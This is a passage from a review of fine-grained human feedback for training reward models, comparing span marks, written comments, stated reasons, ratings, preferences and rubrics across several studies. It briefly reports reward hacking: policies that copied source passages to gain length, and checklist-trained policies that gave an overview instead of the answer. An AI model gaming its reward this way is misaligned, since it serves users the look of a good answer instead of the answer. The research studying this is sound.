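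### Who sets the weights

Training with a separate reward for each criterion requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Wu and colleagues searched for weights that let all three rewards rise during training. They then varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
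| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Changing this weight moved factuality by 0.100, nearly three times the difference between training on error marks and on preferences. At a weight of 0.4, the policy trained on error marks scored lower on factuality than the one trained on preferences (0.760 versus 0.781). The factuality advantage of error marks therefore depends on the weights as well as the labels.

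The criteria conflict because background information makes an answer more complete but less direct. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average length rose from 102 to 179 and the policy copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the factuality reward, answers became shorter and more direct but contained many more invented facts. The reward formula partly explains the copying, because every correct sentence adds to the total. Detailed labels can therefore reward length too, unless another term in the formula counteracts this.

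Adjustable weights also let the same labels produce both a terse model and a thorough one. With preference labels, the weights are whatever the labelers happened to apply, and changing them means collecting new labels or correcting the old ones.

### Marks and choices from the same annotators

A later study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), comes closer to a clean test because it collected fine-grained and overall labels from the same people on the same answers. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written about a source document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer.

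Collecting the extra detail added only 9% to the time per pair: the full procedure took 455 seconds, and choosing alone took 419. In the extra 36 seconds, annotators marked about ten passages and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which seems remarkably fast. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing between two long answers already requires people to work out what is wrong with them, so writing it down adds little time.

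The researchers gave the marks to the original Llama model instead of training a reward model on them. Llama rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version of the answer then formed a training pair with the next, and the later version counted as the winner. Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings.

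| Training pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Chosen and rejected answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and the model trained on choices corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points (51% to 81% of comparisons), because it rests on 263 comparisons spread over seven models. Using every step gave 1,303 pairs instead of 277, but the extra pairs explain little of the gain, since a model trained on a random 277 of the 1,303 scored almost as high (1620).

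The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the marks, because it has no version in which Llama rewrote its answers without seeing them. Although the human label changed, every model in the table still trained on pairs with a winner and a loser, so the training signal stayed pairwise and holistic. The edited pairs differed in a few specific passages instead of in everything at once, and choosing better pairs also works with ordinary preference labels. The training loss differed too. A variant of DPO worked best for the edited pairs, and ordinary DPO could make the model's output collapse when the two answers were nearly identical.

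The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement reflects incomplete marking rather than real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault and annotators might well endorse each other's marks. This is plausible. Incomplete marking does no harm when a model rewrites only the marked passages, but it would be a problem for a method like Wu and colleagues', which treats unmarked text as free of errors.

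### Written feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used written comments in a similar way. They wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts and had InstructGPT produce 20 revisions of each summary. For each summary, they kept the revision whose embedding was most similar to the feedback's, then trained GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

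Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on revisions to human-written ones 51% of the time (standard error 5 points). The figure was 44% for a GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT itself. In a direct comparison, the model trained on revisions beat the one trained on unrevised summaries 57% of the time (standard error 5 points), which suggests an advantage but doesn't firmly establish one. The revisions did use the feedback, including at least one point from it 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions made without feedback.

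Scheurer and colleagues' study shows that a few comments can be useful, but not that they are more useful than the same hours spent comparing summaries. The researchers did not train any model on preference labels for comparison, and InstructGPT, which wrote the revisions, had itself learned from such labels. The 100 comments also can't be fairly set against the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for the same kind of summary, because GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model. Even so, the smaller model did better against human summaries (61%).

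The usefulness of a comment also depends on how well the model can act on it. When the researchers asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the two smallest did so about 1% of the time. Current models follow instructions far better, so a comment is probably more useful now than in 2022.

### Preferences with stated reasons

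Adding a reason to each preference label is a smaller change because it keeps the comparison. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In each comparison, the preferred attempt handled the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube always had the same color, so the comparisons alone could not separate size from color. The added reason was that the cube was larger.

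Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each attempt into a vector $\phi$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. It then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training requires the first part to account for the preference. The stricter of two versions also penalizes any difference between the two attempts' scores on the remainder. If color belongs to the remainder, the reward model can't use it to account for the preference.

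The test swapped the colors. Among reward models that saw camera images and trained on two tasks, the one without reasons chose correctly in only 17% of the picking comparisons, far below chance, because it was following color. A simpler method that used the same reasons as an extra training target reached 29%, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 71%. The reasons helped, but most of the benefit depended on how training used them. In one of the four tasks with numerical inputs instead of images, however, ReCouPLe scored 86% and the model without reasons scored 91%.

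ReCouPLe does not need a reason for every label. On the picking task with numerical inputs, it was right 82% of the time with all the reasons and 78% with a quarter of them, compared with 54% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on that task alone. Raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the methods without the split.

Because the comparisons stayed the same, this is a fairly clean test of the information in a reason, but it didn't test human labelers. A program produced all the labels and reasons, and in the cube tasks it always gave the true reason. A human labeler who picked answer B for its confident tone might sincerely say they picked it because it was more informative.

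The evidence from real people is more mixed. In the movie experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants who could only confirm or delete a model's guesses about their reasons clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes, even though the predictions hadn't improved. People's satisfaction with a feedback format is therefore weak evidence that it works. Written statements did very well against comparisons in *LILO*, but that experiment also used a language model to simulate the person.

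### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) provides the best-matched evidence on the effect of making labels pairwise. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was better and by how much, on a scale with three levels in each direction, and wrote a justification. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the different labels and tested them on RewardBench.

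| Labels used | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the stated strength of the preference. The weighting removed most of the difference between bare preferences and ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded.

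Ratings and preferences seem to contain somewhat different information, since training on both worked best. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so a five-point rating can miss small differences that a comparison picks up. Early attempts to derive preference labels by comparing ratings also produced weaker reward models.

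The results don't support the idea that separate criteria make a better reward model. Training on all five attributes did slightly worse than training on helpfulness alone, and a helpfulness rating is close to an overall verdict. RewardBench may not be the right test, because it doesn't measure whether a policy trained against the reward model would exploit length or tone. Differences of half a point may also be noise.

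Written justifications did even worse. A type of reward model that reads both answers and names the better one scored 90.0% when trained on the choice alone and 88.1% when trained to write out the annotators' justification first. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can work out why an answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 training pairs and gave annotators little structure for what to write.

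The preference labels in this study were probably better than usual. The annotators had just judged each answer on five attributes, which may have made them think harder about their choice. Three to five annotators labeled each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear average preference. Most preference datasets have one hurried judgment per pair, so the advantage of other formats over typical labels could be larger than it was here.

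### When separate criteria do worse

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim et al., 2024) reports a case in which more detailed feedback produced a worse reward model. The study used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated by nine people for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Another first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was photorealistic or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score.

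The direct model predicted new ratings better than the attribute model. Its lead grew when the researchers fixed the budget and assumed that each attribute cost as much to label as an overall rating. Both models trained on the same human ratings, so the attribute model had strictly more information. It did worse because it computed the overall score only from the attributes, so it missed anything people cared about that the attributes didn't cover. A less rigid design might have avoided this.

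To test what happens when a model has the right attributes, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings from a simple decision tree that used three of the attributes. A model given those three attributes now beat the direct one. Adding the other attributes made little difference, but giving the model only attributes that the tree didn't use made it much worse. Separate criteria help if developers know which ones matter, which nobody knew in the experiment with human ratings.

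Other AI models supplied all the attribute scores, and people might have produced more useful ones. The human labels were ratings, not comparisons, so the experiment tests only the holistic property. The disadvantage also shrank when people compared images that the two reward models had selected. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the other model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

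In these comparisons, the extra time needed for detailed labels also depended on the task. Deciding which image was better overall took 53 seconds on average, while judging the eight image-quality attributes one by one would take 186 seconds in total. Marking passages in CH-Wang and colleagues' long answers added only 9% to the annotation time.

Finding the right categories also takes work. CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot in which three annotators explained their marks in their own words, then sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own error types. Categories don't guarantee accurate labels, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors even when asked about them directly. Wu and colleagues' workers, however, had the relevant passages to check against.

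### Rubrics and checklists

Recent work on rubrics often divides the work between people and models. In *RLBFF* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues started from comments that more than 7,000 people wrote on pairs of answers. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no labels, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers then trained reward models to judge whether an answer meets a given criterion. They report that these models can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on the same amount of data.

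The comparison uses the same prompts and answers, but the new labels judge single answers by single criteria, so both properties of the label change at once. The new labels also come from comments of 50 to 250 words, which take much longer to write than clicking a preference. Agreement was a problem here too. The researchers kept a criterion only if all the other annotators had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million extracted labels to about 100,000, so most of what people wrote was not used to train the reward model.

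Written comments helped in this study and hurt in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The two studies used different datasets and models, but they also used the comments differently. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained the reward model to imitate the comments, while this study extracted specific judgments from them. Ye and colleagues found something similar with feedback from language models: the policy learned more from general advice distilled from a critique than from the raw critique. They also found that, compared with training on a numerical reward, training on advice raised scores less on the training prompts but more on new ones. The numerical reward came from the same rubrics as the advice, so part of the overoptimization seems to come from compressing a detailed assessment into one number.

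In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model writes a list of requirements for each instruction, each simple and objective enough to check on its own. The model wrote better checklists when it was given some candidate answers first. In early experiments, however, policies trained to satisfy the checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overall preference label would probably have caught this, because a person comparing an overview with a real answer would notice that the overview didn't do what the instruction asked.

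Pairwise comparisons can help fill gaps in a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts from human-written rubrics and adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of the policy's answers, so that the rubric can catch errors its writers didn't foresee. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on the human-written rubrics alone. The policy still receives its reward for meeting each criterion.
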